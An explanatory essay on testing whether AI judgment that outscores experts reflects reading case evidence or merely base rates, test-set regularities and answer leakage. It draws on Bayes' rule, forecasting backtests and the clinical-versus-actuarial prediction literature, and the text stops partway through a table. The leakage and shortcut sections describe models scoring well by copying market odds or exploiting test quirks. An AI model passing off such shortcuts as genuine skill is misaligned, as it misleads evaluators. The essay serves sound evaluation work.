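# How to test whether superhuman model judgment comes from case evidence or from base rates

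## How a judge can be right without reading the case

Tests of judgment ask a person or a machine to reach a conclusion under uncertainty, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a government will fall before June. To compare AI systems with human experts, researchers usually give both the same cases and count how often each is right. A system that outscores the experts is called "superhuman". But a system can score well either by drawing the right conclusion from the evidence in each case or by knowing how cases of that kind usually turn out and answering accordingly. Researchers can't tell which it did from the count of correct answers alone.

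In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have some condition. Human readers look at each patient's scan and answer "yes" or "no". They catch 80 of the 100 who have the condition, so their sensitivity is 80%. They clear 765 of the 900 who do not have it, so their specificity is 85%.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers answer "yes" | 80 | 135 | 215 |
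| Readers answer "no" | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The expert readers are right in 845 of 1,000 cases, or 84.5%. A program that always answers "no", without reading any files, is right about all 900 healthy patients and scores 90%. Its score is five and a half points higher than the experts', even though it misses every sick patient.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes a similar case from 1884. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who always answered "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts were still informative. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, or 1.8%, but on 28 of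 the 100 occasions when he forecast one. A tornado was therefore about fifteen times as likely as usual when he forecast one, yet the percentage of correct forecasts ranked him below a forecaster who always said "no". That same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed scoring forecasters by the share of tornadoes they forecast minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which they forecast one. By that measure Finley scores 0.52 and the constant "no" scores zero. The scan readers would score 0.65 and the program zero.

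### Bayes' rule on the same thousand cases

The program exploits a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of cases, before considering the specifics of any one case. Here it is 10%. Doctors call it the pretest probability. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives the example of a common form of glaucoma that affects about 2.5% of south Indians over 40. Any patient of that age at a general eye clinic there has about a 2.5% chance of having it before the doctor asks any questions.

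A base rate always depends on someone's choice of group, called the reference class, and a person belongs to many such groups at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a rodeo that 1,000 people attended but only 10 paid for. Ten of the attendees were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred, who attended, is a Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he is classed as an attendee, 10% if he is classed as a scout and 33% if he is classed as a Canadian. There are no figures for other Canadian scouts because he is the only one. Similarly, an insurer who insists on a reference class of people exactly like the applicant will find no one in it.

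Bayes' rule is the formula for combining a base rate with evidence about the individual case. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, write it in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate and are 1 to 9 here, because 100 patients have the condition and 900 do not. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the outcome holds divided by its probability if it does not. The readers answer "yes" for 80% of patients with the condition and 15% of patients without it, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.15, or about 5.3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 5.3 to 9, or a probability of 37%. This matches the table, where 80 of the 215 patients who got a "yes" have the condition. A "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.85, or about 0.24, which lowers the probability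 to 2.5%.

The readers' findings split patients who all started at a 10% probability into a smaller group at 37% and a larger one at 2.5%. A hospital could act on that information. But 37% is still less than half, so someone who applied Bayes' rule correctly to the findings and cared only about the number of correct yes-or-no answers would answer "no" for all 1,000 patients, as the program does. On this test, using the evidence therefore cannot raise the percentage of correct answers. It can improve scores based on the stated probabilities, because those scores depend partly on how well a judge separates cases that turn out differently, a property known as resolution.

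### Four sources of a correct answer

A judge can get a case right by using the evidence, relying on the base rate, picking up on quirks of the test, or having already seen the answer. All four raise the test score in the same way, but how well the judge does outside the test depends heavily on which one it used.

Population base rates hold in the world outside the test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tests of visual understanding, gives the example "How tall is the refrigerator?" A model can answer fairly well without the picture because refrigerators do not vary much in height. Such knowledge carries over to new cases as long as the new population resembles the old one. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the condition, the always-"no" program's score would drop from 90% to 50%. The human readers' score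 would drop from 84.5% to 82.5% if their sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

Some regularities predict answers only within a particular test set. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, Brown and colleagues found that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In another visual test, CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them, a pattern that comes from how people and software put the questions together. Forecasting tests can have similar patterns when researchers write questions backwards from news reports, which tend to cover what happened rather than what did not. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set. Machine-learning researchers call the use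 of such regularities shortcut learning, which *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news collection, describes as reliance on rules that succeed on benchmark data but fail when the distribution of the data shifts.

A model that gets the right answers without using the case evidence can do much worse on data from a new source. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers trained models to recognise the disease on chest X-rays and then tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where the models lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers' explanation is that the models had picked up marks of where an image came from, which happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data.

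Leakage is a model's access, in training or by search, to the answers it is supposed to infer. It is a particular problem in backtests, where researchers ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains how training can leak an answer even if the model has never seen the question. The training data may include text written after the date from which the model is supposed to forecast. Later events shape both that text and the outcome of the question, so a model that has learned from the text has learned something about the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google searches restricted to pages from before the cutoff date on 393 forecasting questions. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the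 stated probability and what happened (lower is better), was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.10 with badly leaking ones. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

A model can sometimes infer the answer from the fact that a question is in the test. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no" from the date and the fact that the answer is already settled, without any information about her health. They also describe a form of leakage that involves human forecasts instead of outcomes. A model that copies the odds from a prediction market will "match human performance" on that market's questions, but the comparison is circular. Neither shortcut works on a question that is still open and that no human has yet forecast.

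That leaves case evidence, meaning information about the individual case beyond its membership of a reference class, such as the shadow on this scan or a sentence in this interview. Skill at reading it carries over to new cases best of the four, though not perfectly, because it does not depend on the new cases having the same mix of outcomes as the old. In medicine, a test can perform differently in different kinds of patients, which is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive result had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure but only 3.8 in those with higher. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, a positive result would mean a 65% probability of disease in the first group and 30% in the second. The 82.5% for the readers in the specialist clinic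 is therefore optimistic.

Much of a model's accuracy on a real test might come from something other than evidence in the case. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined tests in which a model reads an interview and predicts the person's score on each symptom of depression. In their opening example, the model predicts no sleep disturbance, which matches the recorded score, but the interview never mentioned sleep. They judged that the transcript had too little evidence, or none, to determine the score in 82.8% of 2,744 participant-symptom pairs. Among the predictions that matched the recorded score, between 69.2% and 96.9% lacked sufficient support in the dialogue, depending on the model and the prompt.

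Those last percentages rest on only 87 pairings, and a panel of other language models judged what counted as sufficient, though a blinded check by humans supported the main gap. The percentages also do not show that the models ignored the evidence, and Xu and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that they did. A model may have read the interview carefully, found nothing relevant, and fallen back on the most common answer. When the transcript contains no relevant evidence, a model can do little else except decline to answer. A correct answer on such an item is therefore almost no evidence that the model can read interviews. Xu and colleagues mention the rule "most people in this corpus score 0 on sleep disturbance". It is hard to say whether a model that learned this rule has learned a population base rate or a test-set regularity, because that depends on whether the people in the corpus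 are like the people the model will meet next.

### The objection that base rates are legitimate evidence

A judge who ignores the base rate is making a mistake, because Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the case evidence. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) gives the standard demonstration. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness to a night-time accident identifies the cab as Green. The witness tells the colors apart correctly 80% of the time. Most people who try the problem put the chance that the cab was Green at or near 80%. The right answer is 41%, because the prior odds of Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4.

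Kahneman and Tversky found the same error with a different test. They told one group of subjects that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, told a second group that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and asked both how likely each man was to be an engineer. Whatever a sketch contained, the odds in the second group should have been 5.44 times those in the first, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out when they are compared. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, the subjects correctly answered 30% and 70%, but once they had a description, even an uninformative one, they ignored the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky note that, in statistical theory, a judge may ignore the base rate only when expecting to be infallible.

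The objection is correct as far as inference goes. Critics of AI scores therefore sometimes miss a real advantage, which is that a model may outperform people simply because it uses base rates and they neglect them. This advantage is different from reading scans better.

Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence, but the always-"no" program supplies no evidence. It answers "no" whether the patient is sick or well, so the likelihood ratio of its answer is exactly 1, and anyone who consults it is left with the 10% they started with. The program is right about 90% of the patients in this population. There is nothing wrong with using the base rate, but it is false to claim that the program reads scans better than the experts. Its 90% accuracy doesn't support that claim, because the prior alone would produce the same accuracy.

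Lawyers have debated a similar question for decades. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, begin with a case in which a bus causes harm and a witness, who is about 70% reliable, identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. Courts readily accept such testimony but are reluctant to rely on bare statistics about whose buses run in the area, even when the statistics give the same probability. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, attribute the difference to whether the evidence responds to the truth (their "Sensitivity" is a broader idea than the detection rate of a medical test). If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have named another company, but the statistics would have been the same. Whatever the merits of this as a theory of law, a judge's answers must respond to the truth in this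 way to support a claim that the judge reads the evidence. The program's answers do not, because it would still have answered "no" if the patient had been sick.

A more awkward version of the objection concerns the line between base rates and case evidence. A patient's age can count as evidence about her, or it can define a narrower reference class. Roth and Tolbert argue that training a statistical model ultimately amounts to finding such classes automatically, which suggests that reading a case just means assigning it to a very narrow class. Probably no line suits every purpose, but an evaluator can draw one for a given test by stating beforehand which group the cases come from ("adults referred for this scan") and counting everything else in the file as case evidence.

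To measure how much the evidence contributed to a model's judgment, we need its probability both before and after it saw the evidence. A model that says 37% may have started there and learned nothing, or started at 10% and seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.3. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for the probability of a biological hypothesis before showing any evidence, and again as they revealed up to 16 experimental results. The change in log odds at each step is the weight the model gave to that result, whatever its starting point.

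Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% gave a Brier score of 0.25. Neither of the two frontier models tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, did significantly better, so their Brier scores gave no clear sign that they had used the evidence. Yet each model rated a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a randomly chosen false one about three times in four, and its confidence in the right answer grew as it received more evidence. Igoe and colleagues attribute the poor scores mainly to calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In their account, the models used the evidence but stated probabilities that were too low.

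## What studies of clinicians and statistical formulas found

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with simple formulas since the 1920s. In a typical study, experts read people's files, and often interview them, then predict how each person will turn out. Psychologists call this clinical judgment. The researchers also make predictions about the same people with an actuarial formula, a fixed statistical rule that uses a few recorded variables, and compare the accuracy of the two methods. The formula is usually at least as accurate as the experts, even though a calculation as simple as adding two numbers involves no deep understanding of the person.

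### Parolees, freshmen and shock therapy

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the research back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted the favorable ones. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the results for two prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Burgess's count. Their predictions of failure were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also set aside an unknown number of men as doubtful, while the count covered everyone.

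In 1943 Theodore Sarbin published a study of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota that compared two ways of predicting their grades. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation that Sarbin had fitted to an earlier group. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, had those two numbers as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Among the men, the equation's predictions correlated 0.45 with actual grades and the counselors' predictions 0.35 (1 is perfect and 0 is useless). Among the women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this a tie in 1954, but Grove and Meehl later counted the men's gap as significant. Either way, the interview and the extra tests gave the counselors no measurable advantage.

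A 1941 study by Wittman of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia found a wider gap between formula and clinicians. Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict which of five outcomes, from remission to no improvement, each of 343 patients would reach. Hospital psychiatrists made the same predictions at a conference before treatment. Averaged over all the patients, Grove and Meehl's figures give about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. Because 139 of the patients did not improve, predicting "unimproved" for everyone would have been correct 41% of the time, about four points below the psychiatrists. Many items on the scale were impressions of the kind that psychiatric staff formed every day, which suggests that the psychiatrists went wrong in combining their impressions.

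In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl collected studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. He counted 16 to 20, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl write that the one exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalizing because nearly all the studies dealt with predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and most gave little information about how skilled the clinicians were.

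### What the reviews counted

In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl summarized the research in *Science*. By then there were nearly 100 comparisons of clinicians with formulas, and the three concluded that the formulas were superior. They held that, for a fair comparison, researchers should give both the same data and test the formula on cases that weren't used to build it.

William Grove and four colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis in full in 2000, four years after Grove and Meehl had described it. It covers 617 comparisons from 136 studies of health and human behavior. The researchers took the median difference within each study and counted the formula or the clinicians as clearly better only if that difference was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two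 were about equal in 64. The full report puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. The tally depends on the method of analysis, so the report also gives ranges. The formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. In their strictest set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that 52% of those comparisons favored the formula and 10% the clinician.

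The results differ for medical prognosis. In 41 studies that compared statistical models directly with clinicians, the median model had a 73% chance of ranking a patient who went on to have the outcome above one who did not, versus 71% for clinicians. Slightly more of the 124 comparisons favored the clinicians than the models. Most of these studies had a high risk of bias, so they do not show that clinicians are better, but they do make it unsafe to assume that the psychological results apply to medicine.

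| Evidence | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and Meehl, health and behavior | 136 studies | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, mental health | 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Medical prognosis | 124 comparisons | 25% | 47% | 28% |

In the last row, "about equal" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

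In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl describe, the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinicians. When clinicians did worse than the formula, the cause therefore cannot have been missing information, though their extra information may explain the cases where they did better. Grove and Meehl also found that experience and years of training made almost no difference to how well clinicians did against the formula.

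### Goldberg's study of psychosis and neurosis

Lewis Goldberg tested how well clinicians could use the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) to tell patients with a psychosis, such as schizophrenia, from patients with a neurosis, such as severe anxiety. The MMPI, which psychologists also used for other purposes, is a long true-or-false questionnaire that produces scores on about a dozen scales. Meehl had expected a weighted sum of the scores to beat beginners at this task but not experts, because he thought the meaning of one score depended on the others and only a skilled reader could take in the whole pattern.

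In his 1965 study, Goldberg showed 29 psychologists, some experienced and some still in training, the profiles of 861 patients whose diagnoses he knew. The psychologists judged each patient from the profile alone. Goldberg also tried many formulas. One simple rule adds a patient's scores on three scales (L, Pa and Sc), subtracts the scores on two others (Hy and Pt), and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. The rule was right about 70% of the time, while the psychologists averaged 62% and the best of them reached 67%. Since the psychologists and the rule worked from the same scores, the difference in accuracy must come from how they used them.

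Goldberg later gave the rule to experts and let them depart from it when they saw fit. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that the experts' judgments were still less valid than the rule alone. They also describe a similar experiment in which researchers told people, correctly, that of the leading candidates for a Most Valuable Player award in baseball, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse at picking winners than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following it every time.

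In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg built a linear model of each of the same 29 psychologists, using a weighted sum of the MMPI scores to reproduce that psychologist's judgments as closely as possible. He fitted the models to the judgments, not to the true diagnoses, so they contained no knowledge that the psychologists lacked. Even so, the models had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, slightly higher than the psychologists' 0.28. Linear models fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46 on new cases.

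### The lens model

A model can beat the judge it copies because it leaves out the judge's inconsistency. Someone who reads the same profile on Monday and on Friday may give two different answers, but a weighted sum always gives the same one. The lens model, a standard tool in this research, separates that effect from others. Its equation is:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The example values below are for an invented judge.

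| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between the judge's answers and the outcomes | to be found |
| Re | Correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them | 0.7 |
| Rs | Correlation between the judge's answers and a linear model of those answers | 0.8 |
| G | Correlation between the best formula's predictions and those of the model of the judge | 0.9 |
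| C | Correlation between what the formula misses in the outcomes and what the model of the judge misses in the answers | 0.1 |

The first term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.504. The second is 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6, or about 0.043. Their sum, r, is about 0.55.

The best formula would have scored 0.70. This judge weights the facts slightly wrongly, so a copy that applied the judge's weights with perfect consistency would score G·Re, or 0.63. The judge applies them inconsistently, which lowers the score by 0.13, but also uses information the formula lacks, which adds 0.04. The judge therefore scores 0.54, below both the best formula and the copy.

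C shows whether a judge gets something from a case that a weighted sum cannot. It is positive if the judge tends to go above their usual weighted sum when the outcome is higher than the best formula predicts, and below it when the outcome is lower. The judge might have noticed an informative combination of facts or a fact that nobody recorded. The judge in the example would need a C of about 0.29 to match the copy and about 0.46 to match the best formula.

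Dawes and colleagues report that the part of human judgment that a linear model leaves out is consistently unrelated to accuracy, which means that C is close to zero. Goldberg's MMPI data are a partial exception. The part of the psychologists' judgments that their linear models missed correlated with what the linear formula missed, so the psychologists were detecting some real patterns, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency. A low C may mean that the judge has no insight beyond the formula, or that noise in the judge's answers hides that insight. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann combined many lens-model studies and found that correcting for measurement error increased the components of the lens-model equation and also made models of judges look more successful.

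### Equal weights

Dawes found that a formula can predict better than human judges even if its weights are not optimal. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he calls a linear model "improper" if its weights are chosen by a non-optimal method, such as making them all equal. In one example, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. The equal weights also predicted better than weights that Dawes fitted to half of the students and tested on the other half. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he had argued that even linear models with random weights could beat real judges, as long as each weight had the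 right sign.

In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells Dawes's example of a formula for predicting whether a marriage is happy: how often the couple has sex minus how often they argue. In one small data set, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The formula was therefore right for 40 of 42 couples (95%), while calling every couple happy would have been right for 30 (71%).

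Better weights usually help a little. Grove and Meehl found that fitted formulas did best and that plain sums of raw scores did less well. But someone also has to know which facts to record and which direction each one points, and experts are often good at that. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then gave each patient an overall severity rating. The overall ratings barely predicted how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted it modestly. The pathologists had seen useful information on the slides but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating.

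### When a test adds to the base rate

Experts can also do worse than formulas because they pay too little attention to base rates. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), Meehl and Rosen argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone. They complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether most published tests met this standard.

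One of Meehl and Rosen's examples is a questionnaire for screening army recruits. It picked out 55% of those who would adjust badly to military life and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. If 5% of 10,000 recruits adjust badly, the questionnaire flags 275 of the 500 poor adjusters and 1,805 others. It classifies 79.7% of the recruits correctly, whereas passing everyone would classify 95% correctly. Only 13% of the recruits it flags will actually adjust badly. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) recounts that Meehl and Rosen noticed their colleagues tended to confuse the percentage of poor adjusters who are flagged with the percentage of flagged recruits who adjust badly. A psychologist who knows that the test catches 55% of poor adjusters may think a flagged recruit has a 55% chance of being one.

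When fewer than half of the cases have the outcome, a test is more accurate than always answering "no" only if its correct alarms outnumber its false ones. By Bayes' rule, this means the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of a positive result must be greater than 1. For the scan readers in the earlier example, the product is only about 0.6. They would beat any constant answer at base rates between about 16% and 81%.

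Meehl and Rosen's standard treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine, where missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A test that fails the standard can therefore still be worth using. But a count of correct answers also treats all mistakes as equal, so anyone who uses such a count to claim that a judge is good has to show that the judge meets the standard.

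### The dispute over base-rate neglect

Psychologists disagree about how much people neglect base rates, as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did when judging engineers and lawyers. In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), Jonathan Koehler reviewed that experiment and many later ones and concluded that psychologists had overstated the effect. He argued that people almost always give base rates some weight, and give them more when they have learned them from experience or can think of them as frequencies. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, by Dawes and three colleagues, instead summarizes earlier research as showing that people used base rates only when the experimenter supplied them, and that even irrelevant base rates then affected their answers.

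Koehler also doubted that ignoring a base rate is always a mistake. One commentary on his article, *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), argues that the fallacy depends on laboratory problems in which each piece of information is clearly either a base rate or a fact about the individual. Information in real situations is seldom labeled this way, so the fallacy may not even be definable there. Levi, in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes being permitted to set one's probability equal to a base rate from being required to. Often a broad group has a precise base rate and a narrower, more relevant group has only a vague one. A judge who moves away from the precise figure then has not necessarily made an error.

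Koehler's point about experience affects comparisons between people and machines. A doctor who has worked in one clinic for twenty years has probably learned how common each disease is there. If researchers test her on files in which half the patients are ill, that knowledge misleads her, while a program trained on similar files already reflects the right base rate. Base-rate neglect also cannot explain every case in which people did worse than formulas. Ignoring a single base rate shifts all of a judge's estimates in the same direction without changing their order, so it would do little to lower correlations like those of Sarbin's counselors.

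### The broken leg

Meehl described a kind of case in which a person should overrule the formula. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will rightly put the chance that he goes close to zero. The table doesn't include broken legs, which are too rare for records of past Fridays to show their effect, but people know that a broken leg makes going out difficult.

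People see exceptions like the broken leg where there are none. Suppose a clinician predicts Glotz's behavior on 1,000 Fridays. On 10 of them Glotz has a broken leg and stays home. The clinician notices every time and rightly overrides the table, which gains 10 correct answers. But the clinician also has a hunch on 30 ordinary Fridays that Glotz will stay home, and Glotz goes anyway on 27 of them. Those hunches lose 27 correct answers and gain 3, so overall the clinician gets 14 fewer right than the table.

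When clinicians said "this one is different," Meehl's answer was to keep a record of how often they were right. Several studies amount to such a record. In a study by Melton, 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen, and those who knew a formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula. At the University of Oregon, the psychology department had begun to screen out graduate applicants with low scores. Dawes and his colleagues recount that he secretly passed his committee any low scorer who seemed to have special strengths. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission, because other applicants always had better scores and comparable strengths.

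These results show that people override formulas too often. But averages over ordinary cases include too few broken legs to show whether people can recognize one, so an evaluator who wants to test this has to add such cases deliberately.

### Objections to the comparisons

Some critics object that the experiments were artificial. In his notebook entry *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi contrasts them with research on "fast and frugal" heuristics, in which people using simple rules of thumb judge well under natural conditions. He wonders whether the experiments fail to capture how clinicians normally work, but cannot decide between the possible explanations. Reading MMPI profiles without meeting the patient is artificial, but Sarbin's counselors interviewed their students, and the officials in a Pennsylvania study that Dawes and colleagues describe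 were making real parole decisions. About a quarter of the prisoners they released failed on parole within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted who would fail (the highest correlation was 0.06), whereas a formula with three variables reached a correlation of 0.22. Even that is weak, which suggests that parole failure was hard for anyone to predict.

Meehl thought formulas would win about as often if they were compared with the best clinician instead of the average one, which some consider a fairer test. In Goldberg's study, even the best psychologist did worse than the rule. Choosing the best clinician after seeing the results is also misleading, because someone in any group of equally good guessers will score highest by luck.

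Recht makes a more fundamental objection. He accepts that formulas win these contests but thinks that scoring by averages largely decides the result in advance. Take all the patients whose recorded data are identical and suppose that a share q of them have the outcome. A judge who gives each of them the probability p has an average Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q, so the best possible answer is the base rate of that group. A clinician who gives different answers about these patients will do worse on average, unless the clinician knows something that is not in the data. This proves that the best formula in hindsight cannot lose on the same data, but a formula built from old cases can, particularly if the population has changed, so the experiments were still worth doing. AI systems also mostly compete on average scores over fixed data, which gives them the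 same advantage that the formulas had.

Clinicians and formulas also often have different information, which can favor either side. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study in which intensive-care doctors predicted survival better than a scoring system did. The doctors had examined the patients, while the system used only recorded measurements. The doctors may have done better because they weighed the evidence well or because they saw facts at the bedside that the system lacked, and the study cannot separate these explanations. A later version of the system did better than doctors' judgment.

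*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that doctors should not be required to follow guidelines just because formulas predict better. It points out that psychologists compared predictions of illness, not choices of treatment. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the probability of illness, and accuracy at predicting who is ill is weak evidence of how well someone estimates that probability.

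### A formula as a third contestant

Simple sums were outscoring trained professionals long before language models existed. Sarbin's equation owed its accuracy to sensible weights applied the same way every time, not to a better understanding of students than the counselors who had interviewed them had. An AI system may beat experts for the same reasons, and by using base rates that experts neglect, without reading cases any better than they do.

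To check for this, evaluators can test an actuarial formula alongside the model and the experts, using new cases and giving the formula the same recorded data. An AI system that classified Goldberg's patients with 68% accuracy would have beaten all 29 psychologists, and its makers could truthfully have called it better than the experts, but it would have done worse than a rule that uses five numbers. If it had scored 80%, the rule could not have accounted for the result, and evaluators would have had reason to ask what else the system had found in the profiles.

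Aptitude scores and prior convictions are facts about the individual, so a formula that uses them uses a small part of the case evidence. It therefore can't replace a baseline that uses none. A model that only ties with the formula may be using that same evidence or something else of equal value. An evaluator can check by calculating the lens model's C for an AI system, just as for a psychologist. A clearly positive C would mean that the system's departures from a weighted sum tend to be right, although the cause could still be a quirk of the test or leaked answers.

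An AI system might also beat experts without knowing more than they do, as Goldberg's models of his psychologists did. Language models learn largely from what people have written, including the judgments of doctors and other professionals. A model that learned to imitate the typical expert, without any one expert's lapses, could outscore most experts by being more consistent. Comparing it with a simple formula fitted to the experts' own answers would show how much of its lead consistency alone could explain.

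## Stating the claim and setting up the human comparison

The word "superhuman" has no agreed meaning. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), a scale that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, reserves it for systems that outperform 100% of people. A system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults is only "expert". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Reports of test results often use "superhuman" to mean only that a model scored higher than the average test-taker.

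### Rewriting a vague claim

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, used the word "superhuman" for MAI-DxO, a medical system built at Microsoft. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about a patient, requests history and test results from a language model that has the full case file, and then commits to a diagnosis. MAI-DxO was right in 85.5% of cases at its most accurate setting, while the 21 physicians who took the test averaged 19.9%.

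A vague version of the claim is "MAI-DxO has superhuman diagnostic judgment." A version that someone could check is:

MAI-DxO correctly diagnoses more of the 56 most recent of these published cases than 21 American and British generalists do on average when working alone, without search engines or AI. A language model grades every answer using a rubric that physicians wrote.

The second sentence states the task, the population of cases, the people and the score. It also shows how little the result covers. For example, none of the patients was healthy, so the test cannot show how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

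The rewritten claim is only about accuracy. A claim about reading evidence needs a separate sentence, such as "MAI-DxO's diagnosis changes when relevant findings change, and its accuracy drops when those findings are withheld." Either sentence can be true without the other. The always-"no" program was more accurate than the scan readers without reading any scans. The models that judged biological hypotheses for Igoe and colleagues used the evidence but scored no better than always answering 50%.

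### Whose judgment the model has to beat

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, show how much a human comparison depends on which people are chosen. They analyzed 1,572 teaching cases that 2,069 doctors and medical students had solved on an online platform. An answer counted as correct if any of the person's top three diagnoses matched the case author's. To form a team, the researchers combined the lists of people who had worked separately, adding up weights of 1 for a first choice, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third.

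| Human baseline | Correct |
|---|---|
| Medical students | 55.8% |
| All individuals | 62.5% |
| Attending (senior) physicians | 63.9% |
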